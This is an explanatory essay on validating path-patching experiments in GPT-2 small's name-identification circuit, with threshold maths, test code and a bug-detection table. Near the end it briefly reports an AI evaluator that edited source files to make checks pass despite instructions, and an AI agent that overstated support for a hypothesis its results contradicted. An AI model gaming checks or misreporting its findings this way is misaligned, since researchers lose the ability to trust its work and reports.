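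One published result seems to support that arrow. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three Name Movers and repeated the sweep to the output, the S-Inhibition Heads were among the heads that now raised the logit difference directly. Their direct effects are small in the intact model, but a student who forgets that the result depends on the knockout could cite it as confirmation.

Labels can also be less exact than they look in a diagram. Wang and colleagues picked the eight Backup Name Movers using a 2% threshold, which they call arbitrary, on effect size in the damaged model. Only four of these heads behave much like Name Movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 prefers the wrong name, and 9.7 attends to S2 and writes negatively. A student who finds that 11.2 favours "John" hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

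### How thresholds turn scores into arrows

A grid has 144 numbers, and a diagram needs a yes or no for each. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, automate this decision with two rules. If X is the set of scores for one receiver, a sender with score x passes the first rule when

|x| − |mean of X| > K′ × (standard deviation of X)

K′ = K + 2 / √(l × H)

Here l is the sender's layer, H is the number of heads per layer, and K is a constant between 1 and 2.5. The added term makes the test stricter for early layers, whose scores the paper treats as noisier. The term is 0.58 in GPT-2 small's first layer (l = 1) and 0.17 in its last (l = 12). The second rule rejects all senders for a receiver unless at least one score exceeds a fixed minimum. Every head that passes both rules becomes a receiver, and the procedure repeats until no receivers remain.

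The minimum matters because the standard deviation only measures how unusual a score is within its own grid. If all 144 scores were random noise from a normal distribution with mean zero, about seven would still pass at K′ = 2, and the student would draw arrows from those heads into a receiver that depends on none of them.

With a relative threshold, false scores can also remove true arrows. Suppose three heads score −1, a fourth scores −0.5, and the other 140 score zero. With K′ = 2, the cutoff is 0.32 by hand calculation, so all four pass. Now suppose a missing freeze gives four of the zero-scoring heads a score of −2. The standard deviation rises, the cutoff becomes 0.79, and the head at −0.5 drops out although its own score hasn't changed.

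Andersen and colleagues tried 16 combinations of K and the minimum on the name task in GPT-2 small. To measure performance, they gave every head outside the circuit its counterfactual output and calculated how much of the full model's logit difference remained. These are some of their results:

| Minimum score | K | Heads in the circuit | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.5 | 13 | 27% |
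| 0.02 | 1.5 | 19 | 53% |
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 21 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 25 | 105% |
| 0.001 | 2.5 | 27 | 106% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 115 | 114% |

Every row uses the same model and method, so the ninefold range in circuit size comes from the thresholds alone. When the same researchers compared circuits found by manual and automatic path patching, the manual circuit had 15 heads and the automatic one had 21, with 14 in common.

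Their algorithm returns a set of heads without recording which receiver led to each one, and it adds each head only once. The result therefore doesn't show whether an S-Inhibition Head entered wrongly, through the sweep to the output, or correctly, through the Name Movers' queries. This is fine for finding the members of a circuit, which was the purpose, but a student who wants to draw arrows between heads has to record the receivers separately.

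### Why common validation misses a false arrow

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit against three criteria. F(C) is the mean logit difference when they knock out every head outside the circuit C, and F(M) is the mean logit difference of the full model M.

- **Faithfulness:** F(C) should be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56.
- **Completeness:** the circuit and the model should stay close when both lose the same set of heads K, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K.
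- **Minimality:** for every head there should be some set of other heads whose removal makes that head matter. Each of the 26 heads accounted for at least 1% of the original logit difference.

A deliberately naive circuit was built to check how demanding these tests were. It contained the Name Movers, the S-Inhibition Heads, the Previous Token Heads, two Induction Heads and two Duplicate Token Heads. It had half as many heads as the full circuit, but its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it matched the model at least as well as the full circuit did. This was probably because it left out both the backup heads, which help, and the negative heads, which hurt.

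Completeness exposes the naive circuit. Without the Name Movers, it has no heads left to copy the name, whereas the full model keeps 95% of its logit difference because the backup heads take over. The full circuit did well when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But a greedy search, which built up K one head at a time, found sets on which the full circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One such set was 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2, which mixes three classes and has no obvious interpretation. The naive circuit had similarly large gaps under this search. (Students who reproduce it should know that the text and the pseudo-code disagree. The text describes maximising the gap between circuit and model, but the pseudo-code picks the head whose removal changes the circuit's own score most.)

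None of these tests can detect a false arrow, because they all remove heads and leave the connections among the remaining heads as they are in the model, whatever the student has drawn. Two diagrams with the same heads but different arrows therefore get identical scores on all three criteria.

A more recent pair of definitions has the same limitation when applied to heads. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) sets components outside the circuit to their average activations and computes

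faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the chosen measure and ∅ means that every component is at its average. Completeness there is a different test from the one Wang and colleagues use. It removes the circuit itself, which should leave the model no better off than removing everything. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. In the chain of three heads, with 0 as the replacement value, the set of d, s and n gets exactly those scores. That includes the diagram with six arrows, three of which are false.

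Backup heads can make a knockout seem to confirm the mistaken belief that the S-Inhibition Heads write directly to the output. A student testing this might reason that if these heads work only through the Name Movers, removing the Name Movers should ruin the answer. The logit difference falls by just 5%, so the student concludes that the S-Inhibition Heads must be writing the name themselves. This inference fails because the backup heads write the name when the Name Movers are removed.

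Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, criticise the original evaluation for this mismatch. The published circuit specifies connections between heads at particular positions, but the faithfulness test removed heads. When Miller and colleagues instead removed all connections outside the circuit, keeping the specified positions, the circuit recovered well over 100% of the logit difference on the median prompt, compared with 87% in the original test. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so it still doesn't match the model's behaviour. They also point out that two heads can each be important while the connection between them is not. A student who finds the right heads but guesses the connections can therefore easily draw arrows for connections that have no effect.

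Even a test described as using connections can be too lenient. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared two circuit tests in five Pythia models. The strict test kept only the selected connections, while the lenient test kept every outgoing connection of any component that had at least one selected connection. For the connections shared by all experimental conditions, the lenient test gave accuracies 22 to 85 percentage points higher, with the largest gap in the largest model. A student who uses the lenient test would be scoring connections that aren't in the circuit diagram.

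The knockout procedure can also produce part of the correct answer. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the published circuit on prompts that repeat both names, made by inserting a few words such as "Mary was happy" before the part where John gives the drink. The circuit's supposed algorithm removes repeated names, so it should fail on these prompts. But the circuit's logit difference was 2.72, higher than the full model's 2.12. When "Mary" appeared three times, the circuit scored 3.17 and the model 1.23.

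They traced this to the evaluation. The knockout removes the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads' outputs at every position except S2, which always holds the wrong answer. This all but forces the S-Inhibition Heads to suppress the right token. In the full model, head 8.6 splits its attention between S2 and the second "Mary", while in the isolated circuit it attends mostly to S2. The problem doesn't appear on ordinary prompts with one repeated name. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) is among the recent papers that still treat faithfulness as a fragile measure, and it names the choice between removing nodes and removing edges as one reason.

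### When a different diagram is not a bug

A student's diagram can also differ from the published one even if the code is correct. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task. The model sees a sequence of random words, then the first five again, and must produce the sixth. They varied how common the words were and repeated each extraction three times with fresh samples.

In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three extractions for the same word frequency. Yet circuits tested on data from another sample were, on average, 99% to 102% as accurate as they were on their own data. The paper concludes that the search picks one of many subgraphs that do the same computation. Connections found for at least three of the five word groups recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest, where the estimate was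 unreliable.

This evidence applies only partly to a student's trace. The extractions used ACDC, which removes connections one at a time. If two routes can replace each other, removing one makes the other necessary, so a small difference in the data can decide which one survives. Path patching by hand scores each sender in an otherwise intact model, so its results should vary less. With the same prompt pairs, they should vary only by rounding error. A weak arrow that appears for some samples of prompts but not others may be harmless variation. But if the S-Inhibition Heads have larger direct effects than the Name Movers on the published kind of prompts, there is almost certainly a bug.

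The correct arrows in a circuit diagram can depend on the prompts. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on their altered prompts, they found the same heads as in the original circuit, but with additional connections from the extra names. Comparing only the heads would miss this difference. The edge overlap with the original was 92% for the prompts with two mentions of "Mary" and 85% for those with three.

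### Stopping when the plot looks right

Knowing the published answer makes the exercise easier to check, but students who see the expected heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) in their grid will probably move on, whereas a blank grid would send them looking for a bug. They therefore miss bugs that leave those heads visible, such as a partly missing freeze or a patch that mixes queries, keys and values. There appear to be no data on how often this happens.

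Thresholds make the problem worse, because the student can adjust them after seeing the result. The published circuit has 26 heads, and two of the settings that Andersen and colleagues tried give 25 and 27 heads. If a student tries several settings and keeps the one that gives closest to 26 heads, the similar size is not evidence that the code works.

An experiment on AI agents gives some indirect evidence of how prior knowledge can hide bad data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tested systems built on Claude Opus 4.1 that run or read experiments and describe what each head does. The researchers mixed the results on the name task with randomly shuffled versions of them, and the descriptions barely got worse until more than 70% of the mixture was noise. The model could list the circuit's heads from memory, although it never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis.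 It may have filled the gaps from memory, but the researchers note that it may also have recovered the real pattern from the noisy data. Its descriptions got much worse at higher noise levels, so it wasn't relying on memory alone.

The published labels can be wrong too. The same researchers checked head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, which earlier work had called a previous-token head, on 150 ordinary texts. It attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The list Claude recalled for GPT-2 also had errors. It put 2.2 among the Duplicate Token Heads as well as the Previous Token Heads, and added 1.4, which isn't in the circuit. A student who asks a language model whether a diagram looks right could replace a correct result with a wrong one.

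## Tests that catch the errors

Nobody has published all 144 correct scores for a student's own prompts, but the student can work out the right answer in advance for some special cases. For example, if the code patches nothing, the model's output must stay the same. The eight tests below use such cases. Students should run them in order, because the early ones are quick and a failure there points to a small part of the code.

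The tests have to call the same function as the real sweep, or they only check a copy of it. It helps to turn pass C of the first exercise into a function that accepts any list of senders, including an empty one:

```python
def pass_c(orig, cf, senders, pos=slice(None), extra=()):
    def make_hook(i):
        new_z = orig[z_name(i)].clone()
        for layer, head in senders:
            if layer == i:
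                new_z[:, pos, head] = cf[z_name(i)][:, pos, head]
        return lambda z, hook: new_z

    saved = {}
    def save(resid, hook):
        saved["final"] = resid.clone()

    hooks = [*extra, *((z_name(i), make_hook(i)) for i in range(12))]
    hooks.append(("blocks.11.hook_out", save))
    model.run_with_hooks(orig_tokens, fwd_hooks=hooks)
    return saved["final"]                    # [N, T, d_model]

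def to_logits(resid):
    return model.unembed(model.ln_final(resid))
```

### Checking the prompts first

None of the eight tests can tell that the index for S2 points to the wrong word, because patching works just as well at the wrong position. A few assertions cover this, provided they use the same token tensors as the model:

```python
row = torch.arange(N)                        # IO, S1, S2: [N]
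assert (orig_tokens[row, IO] == right_name).all()
assert (orig_tokens[row, S1] == wrong_name).all()
assert (orig_tokens[row, S2] == wrong_name).all()
assert (S1 < S2).all()

differs = orig_tokens != cf_tokens
for p in (IO, S1, S2):
    differs[row, p] = False
assert not differs.any()                     # only the names may differ
```

The last assertion fails if the two prompts come from different templates, if only one has a start token, or if a two-token name shifts the words after it. The assertions about S1 and S2 fail if the student swaps the two sets of prompts, because the three-name prompts don't repeat a name. The student should call `model.reset_hooks()` before pass A.

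### The eight tests

**Test 1: every head frozen, none patched.** With an empty list of senders, `to_logits(pass_c(orig, cf, []))` must return the original logits for every prompt and position. Each head keeps its original output, so the MLPs and LayerNorms get their usual inputs. The test fails if a freezing hook returns another layer's activations, or if the student stored the activations before the compatibility call that moves the value biases. Repeating the test after the full sweep catches code that edits the cache in place, which passes before the sweep and fails afterwards.

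**Test 2 uses the same prompt for both runs.** The student runs pass A on the original prompt and repeats the sweep. All 144 scores must be zero, because each sender's output is replaced with an identical copy. Unlike test 1, this test runs the code that inserts the replacement, so it catches a hook that reads from one position and writes to another, or a pass A that adds a start token when pass B doesn't.

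**Test 3 sends from the receiver's layer or later.** It uses the second exercise, with the Name Movers' queries as receivers. The 24 senders in layers 10 and 11 must score zero, because they write to the residual stream after all three heads have computed their queries.

**Test 4: patching the sender only at a position other than END.** The student patches each sender at S2 alone, with the final residual stream at END as the receiver. All 144 scores must be zero, because the frozen heads can't carry the change from S2 to END. Patching at "When" wouldn't test the freezing, because the activations there are the same in both prompts and the score would be zero even without it. Patching at END alone must also give the same score as patching at every position.

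A function that ignored the sender would pass all four tests and the companion test, because every score would be zero. The remaining tests pass only if the patch has an effect.

**Test 5: Comparing layer 11 heads with node patching.** No attention heads come after layer 11, so freezing the other heads has no effect when patching a layer 11 head. Path patching from that head to the output, with the MLPs recomputed, must therefore give the same logits as node patching. The student can write the node patching separately in a few lines that replace one head's output and let the model run. TransformerLens also has functions that node patch every head in turn. These are written for denoising, so the student has to pass the original tokens as `corrupted_tokens` and the counterfactual cache as `clean_cache`, and it is easy to swap the two runs by mistake.

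**Test 6: patch every head and the embeddings.** All 144 heads are senders, and an extra hook replaces the starting stream with the one from pass A:

```python
start = "blocks.0.hook_resid_pre"
swap = (start, lambda x, hook: cf[start].clone())
every = [(l, h) for l in range(12) for h in range(12)]
logits = to_logits(pass_c(orig, cf, every, extra=[swap]))
```

The result must match the logits of pass A at every position, because the embeddings and the head outputs determine everything else in the final stream. In the toy network, setting a and b to 0 makes the recomputed m equal 0, so Y is 0, as in the counterfactual run. If the student has frozen the MLP by mistake, a hand calculation gives Y = 1.

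This test also works when the receivers are queries. If the student patches everything in pass C, the saved queries must equal those of the counterfactual run. Pass D must then give the same logits as node patching those queries directly.

**Test 7: compare with direct logit attribution.** With the MLPs and the final scale frozen, the effect of a patch has to equal the change in the sender's attributed score, as the section on LayerNorm derived. A stricter version compares all 768 numbers in the stream before projecting them onto the answer direction:

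```python
def hold(i):
    name = f"blocks.{i}.hook_mlp_out"
    return name, lambda m, hook: orig[name].clone()

final = pass_c(orig, cf, [(l, h)], extra=[hold(i) for i in range(12)])
change = (cf[z_name(l)] - orig[z_name(l)])[:, :, h] @ model.W_O[l, h]
# final - orig["blocks.11.hook_out"] has to equal change
```

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) defines a direct effect by this substitution. It subtracts a component's output from the residual stream just before the final LayerNorm and adds the component's output from the other run, so it needs no pass C. A student can pass the edited stream through the final LayerNorm and use the result as a reference for the version that recomputes the scale.

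**Test 8: check that the frozen heads stayed frozen.** During pass C, a read-only hook registered after the freezing hook at each layer records the head outputs. Every head except the sender must match its output from pass B, and the sender must match its output from pass A at the patched positions. The comparison should use a separate copy of the caches, because if the code edits a cache in place, a comparison with the edited cache will pass even if the head outputs are wrong.

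### Which test catches which error

The table applies to the sweep to the final residual stream, except for test 3, which uses the Name Movers' queries. A cross means the test fails, exposing the error. The entries follow from how the code works, assuming that each test starts with fresh caches, runs through several senders, and takes its expected values from separate code.

| Error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
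|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other head frozen | | | | ✗ | | | ✗ | ✗ |
| Hooks stop at layer 10 | | | | ✗ | ✗ | | ✗ | ✗ |
| MLPs frozen too | | | | | ✗ | ✗ | | |
| Freezing hook undoes the patch | | | | | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Both caches exchanged | ✗ | | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Every freezing hook returns layer 11's outputs | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Patch always replaces head 11 of the layer | | | | | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
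| Whole layer replaced | | | | | ✗ | | ✗ | ✗ |
| Slices of the layer's output treated as heads | | | | | ✗ | | ✗ | ✗ |
| `.clone()` missing | | | | | ✗ | | ✗ | ✗ |
| Final LayerNorm left out | ✗ | ✗ | | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | | |

Tests 5 and 8 together catch every error in the table. If I had time for only two, I would run those, but the pattern of failures across all the tests helps locate the bug. For example, if only tests 5 and 6 fail, the student has probably frozen the MLPs.

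Test 2 is the one people are most likely to think of first, and it doesn't catch the most serious error. If the student forgets to freeze the later heads, those heads recompute. But when both runs use the same prompt, their inputs haven't changed, so they produce their old outputs and every score is zero. Calculated by hand, the toy network gives:

| Test | Correct result | Result without freezing b |
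|---|---|---|
| 2: a is 2 in both runs | score 0 | score 0 |
| 4: a patched at S2 only, in the network with two positions | score 0 | score −6 |
| 7: m frozen | score −2 | score −6 |
| 8: value of b in pass C | 6 | 0 |

Tests 4, 7 and 8 have to include senders from early layers. If a student runs them only on heads in layer 11, the tests will pass even if the code freezes nothing, because there are no later heads whose outputs could change.

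The query versions of tests 3 and 6 catch errors in saving or inserting a query. Both fail if the student skips pass D or inserts the receiver's output from the counterfactual run. Only test 6 fails if the student freezes the query along with the output, because every score is then zero. It is also the only one that fails if the code patches queries, keys and values together, though the difference may be small.

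The tests don't show whether the experiment was a good choice. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), a call for shared guidelines in the field, lists the choice of corrupted prompt among the pitfalls of activation patching and advises researchers to use several kinds. A student who patches from ordinary IOI prompts with new names can pass all eight tests and still find that important heads appear not to matter. The last prompt assertion also passes on these prompts, but an assertion that the counterfactual prompt has three different names would fail.

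### How close is close enough

Test 8 compares copied values, which have to match exactly, so `torch.equal` is the right comparison. *THEIA* (2026), which patches activations in a network trained on three-valued logic, includes a check of this kind. One internal vector had to be the same in both runs, and it matched byte for byte in all 4,719 pairs of inputs.

The other tests compare numbers the model computes by different routes, and rounding makes them differ slightly. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 18, a typical logit for "Mary", are about 0.000002 apart, and rounding errors build up over 12 layers. I would start with an absolute tolerance of 0.001, which is about 0.03% of the published logit difference of 3.56. If the largest discrepancy in test 1 is well below 0.001, the student can tighten the tolerance.

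Relative tolerances don't work for most of these tests because the expected value is zero, which makes any relative error infinite. Comparing the logits prompt by prompt is also better than comparing the averaged score, since errors with opposite signs can cancel in an average.

Low-precision formats make the tests almost useless. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for larger models, neighbouring numbers near 18 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step is 3.5% of the logit difference. GPT-2 small fits easily on any recent laptop in 32-bit precision, so there is no need to use a lower one.

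Raising the tolerance until a narrowly failing test passes can hide a bug. For example, mistakenly leaving layer 11 unfrozen may change most scores only a little. Rounding errors tend to look random and be similar in size across senders. A discrepancy that grows for senders in earlier layers, or appears only in prompts of a particular length, is more likely to be a bug.

### Planting bugs

Tests can contain mistakes too. In the induction-score example, the tests passed because they contained the same wrong formula as the code. Students can check for this by breaking a working function on purpose, which software engineers call mutation testing:

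1. Make sure that all eight tests pass.
2. Change one line, for example by deleting `.clone()` or replacing `range(12)` with `range(11)`.
3. Run all the tests and write down which ones fail.
4. Undo the change and make sure that all the tests pass again.
5. Repeat with the next bug.

The failures should match the table above. If the student deletes the freeze and test 4 still passes, the test is probably patching at a position where the two prompts don't differ, or using only late senders. A crash doesn't count as catching the error, because the real bug may not cause one.

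Some planted changes should make no test fail, such as freezing only the sender's layer and the layers after it.

The fourth step matters because a check can raise an alarm whether or not the bug is present. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) ran into this in *Human Interventions as Labels*, a study of language-model agents that ask unnecessary questions. One of their checks measured how well a dictionary of features, trained by another group, could reconstruct the model's activations. The error was 8.65, which was suspiciously high. By reading the code, they found a bug that seemed to explain it. Their software rewrites the model's weights on loading, which changes the residual stream, but the dictionary needed the original values. After they fixed the bug, the error was still 8.58, because the measure was unsuitable for their pairs of nearly identical prompts.

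Another of their checks did not guarantee, as they had thought, that the run they measured was identical to the run that had produced the behaviour. They had never saved the original token IDs, so the check only compared how the software split the stored prompt into tokens. An outside audit pointed this out, but planting a bug in the original run would also have revealed it.

### The tests that come with ARENA

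An early version of the test file for ARENA's IOI notebook tests only the function that computes the average logit difference, not any of the patching code. Its single test generates random logits for four prompts of five tokens with a vocabulary of six, picks two answer tokens for each prompt, and compares the student's result with its own, both per prompt and averaged.

This test catches a reversed sign or incorrectly selected names. But it takes its logits from the last index, so a student whose shorter prompts end in padding will pass it and still read the wrong position. Nothing in the file checks the hooks, the caches or the freezing. Later versions may test more, but in that version students had to judge their path patching by the plot.

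### Agreement with the published heads

The usual check on the plot is to look for heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.0, 10.7 and 11.10. A grid without them is almost certainly wrong, but all five can still appear if the student forgets the freeze, freezes the MLPs or leaves layer 11 free. The check also can't detect a full swap of the runs if the student has flipped the colour scale.

Before running the sweep, the student should also list the heads that should not appear, which makes the test stricter. According to Wang and colleagues, only a few heads in the final layers have a large direct effect, so a strong score for one of the S-Inhibition Heads in layers 7 and 8 may indicate an error.

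A student who has read the paper on the name task knows the expected answer, which can also distort how they read the evidence. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had AI agents replicate published interpretability studies, including that one. One agent's report concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit it had found kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorised the published conclusion.

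### Agreement with a library

Comparing results with a library is useful only if the library runs the same experiment. The functions in TransformerLens' patching module do node patching, so outside layer 11 their results should differ from those of a correct path-patching function. AutoCircuit, the library that *How To Do Patching Fast* introduces, does edge patching and omits path patching because it generally takes much more computation.

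In GPT-2 small, at least one MLP lies between any head and either the final stream or a head in a later layer. AutoCircuit's scores should therefore differ from those of Wang and colleagues for almost every connection. In the toy network, the library's method gives −2 for the effect on the output, but the correct path-patching score is −3. A student with correct code might see this disagreement and start looking for a bug. A student who has accidentally frozen the MLPs is worse off, because every score will agree with the library's.

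The comparison is still useful if the student freezes the MLPs on purpose. The two implementations should then agree to within rounding if they treat the final LayerNorm the same way. Tests 5 and 6 can check the recomputed MLPs separately. The open-source framework from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues matches the original method better because it lets the user specify which paths to patch, including those through MLPs.

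A library can have bugs of its own. According to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py*, the library's tests run only 47% of the code in that module. Coverage also measures only whether the tests run a line, not whether they check its result.

Updates can also break code that used to work. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes how a new version of Hugging Face's transformers library changed the output of each layer in Llama and Qwen models from a tuple to a plain tensor. An experiment that takes `output[0]` then gets the activations of only the first prompt instead of the whole batch, and may raise no error. Dumas' nnterp library runs tests whenever it loads a model. They check that activations have the expected shapes, that attention weights add up to one, that interventions change the output, and that skipping layers works correctly. These tests caught the change on the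 first day.

Dumas rightly calls nnterp's tests sanity checks, not guarantees. They show that a hook is attached to the right kind of activation and has some effect. A student could pass all of them and still do node patching by accident.

Dumas also points out that libraries like TransformerLens, which reimplement each model, can produce slightly different numerical results from the original. A comparison between two libraries therefore needs a looser tolerance than a comparison within one.

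### A second implementation

Two students can write the function separately, run it on the same token tensors, and compare all 144 scores. The scores should match to within rounding; agreement on which heads stand out is not enough. This comparison is good at catching slips such as a swapped variable or a missing `.clone()`, since two people are unlikely to make the same slip.

Comparing two students' implementations doesn't catch mistakes they share. If both follow instructions that leave out the freeze, both will do node patching and their results will match. The comparison also misses errors in anything they copy from each other or from the notebook, such as the logit difference function or the code that builds the prompts. It helps if one student writes the hooked version and the other writes Algorithm 1 with the missing LayerNorm step added, because the code is very different but should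 give the same numbers.

The quickest way to find out why the scores disagree is to run both functions on the toy network. A result of −3 is correct, −2 means the MLP was frozen, and −9 means nothing was frozen.

### Code written by AI assistants

An AI assistant can supply the second implementation, but it may have been trained on the same tutorials the students used. Two students who ask the same assistant can't treat their versions as independent. The assistant may also write a test that repeats its misunderstanding, so students should derive the expected results themselves.

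Assistants are more useful as checkers if they can run the code. Bai and colleagues built an AI evaluator for interpretability research and tried it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. It agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checks. When it had no access to the code, or couldn't run it, agreement fell to about 45% on average. The evaluator found 67 of the 87 problems the experts found, as well as 51 they had missed.

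The experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one judged each project, so the count of missed problems partly reflects how much time that person had. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, but this includes errors that the AI agents made early on and then fixed. One such error, in a replication, was a shape mismatch when patching individual heads.

In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, even though it was told not to. A student who lets an assistant fix code that fails a test should keep the test file where the assistant can't change it.

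The checks by Zavattari and colleagues, together with audits of the code, caught five bugs, two of which could have led to false conclusions. In one case, the software had left part of a model's attention weights unfilled, so the activations at the last token were the same for every prompt. The check that found this bug required different prompts to give different activations. A student can add the same check before test 1 by asserting that the head outputs at END differ between passes A and B. If they don't, every score in the sweep will be zero.

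The other bug made the unmodified model look worse than it was, so every modification looked better by comparison. They found it by checking that the unmodified model behaved as it had when they first collected their data. The equivalent check for path patching is to compare the baseline logit difference with the published 3.56 before looking at any scores. A student's own prompts won't give exactly that number, but a baseline near or below zero means something is wrong with the prompts, the names or the position of END.
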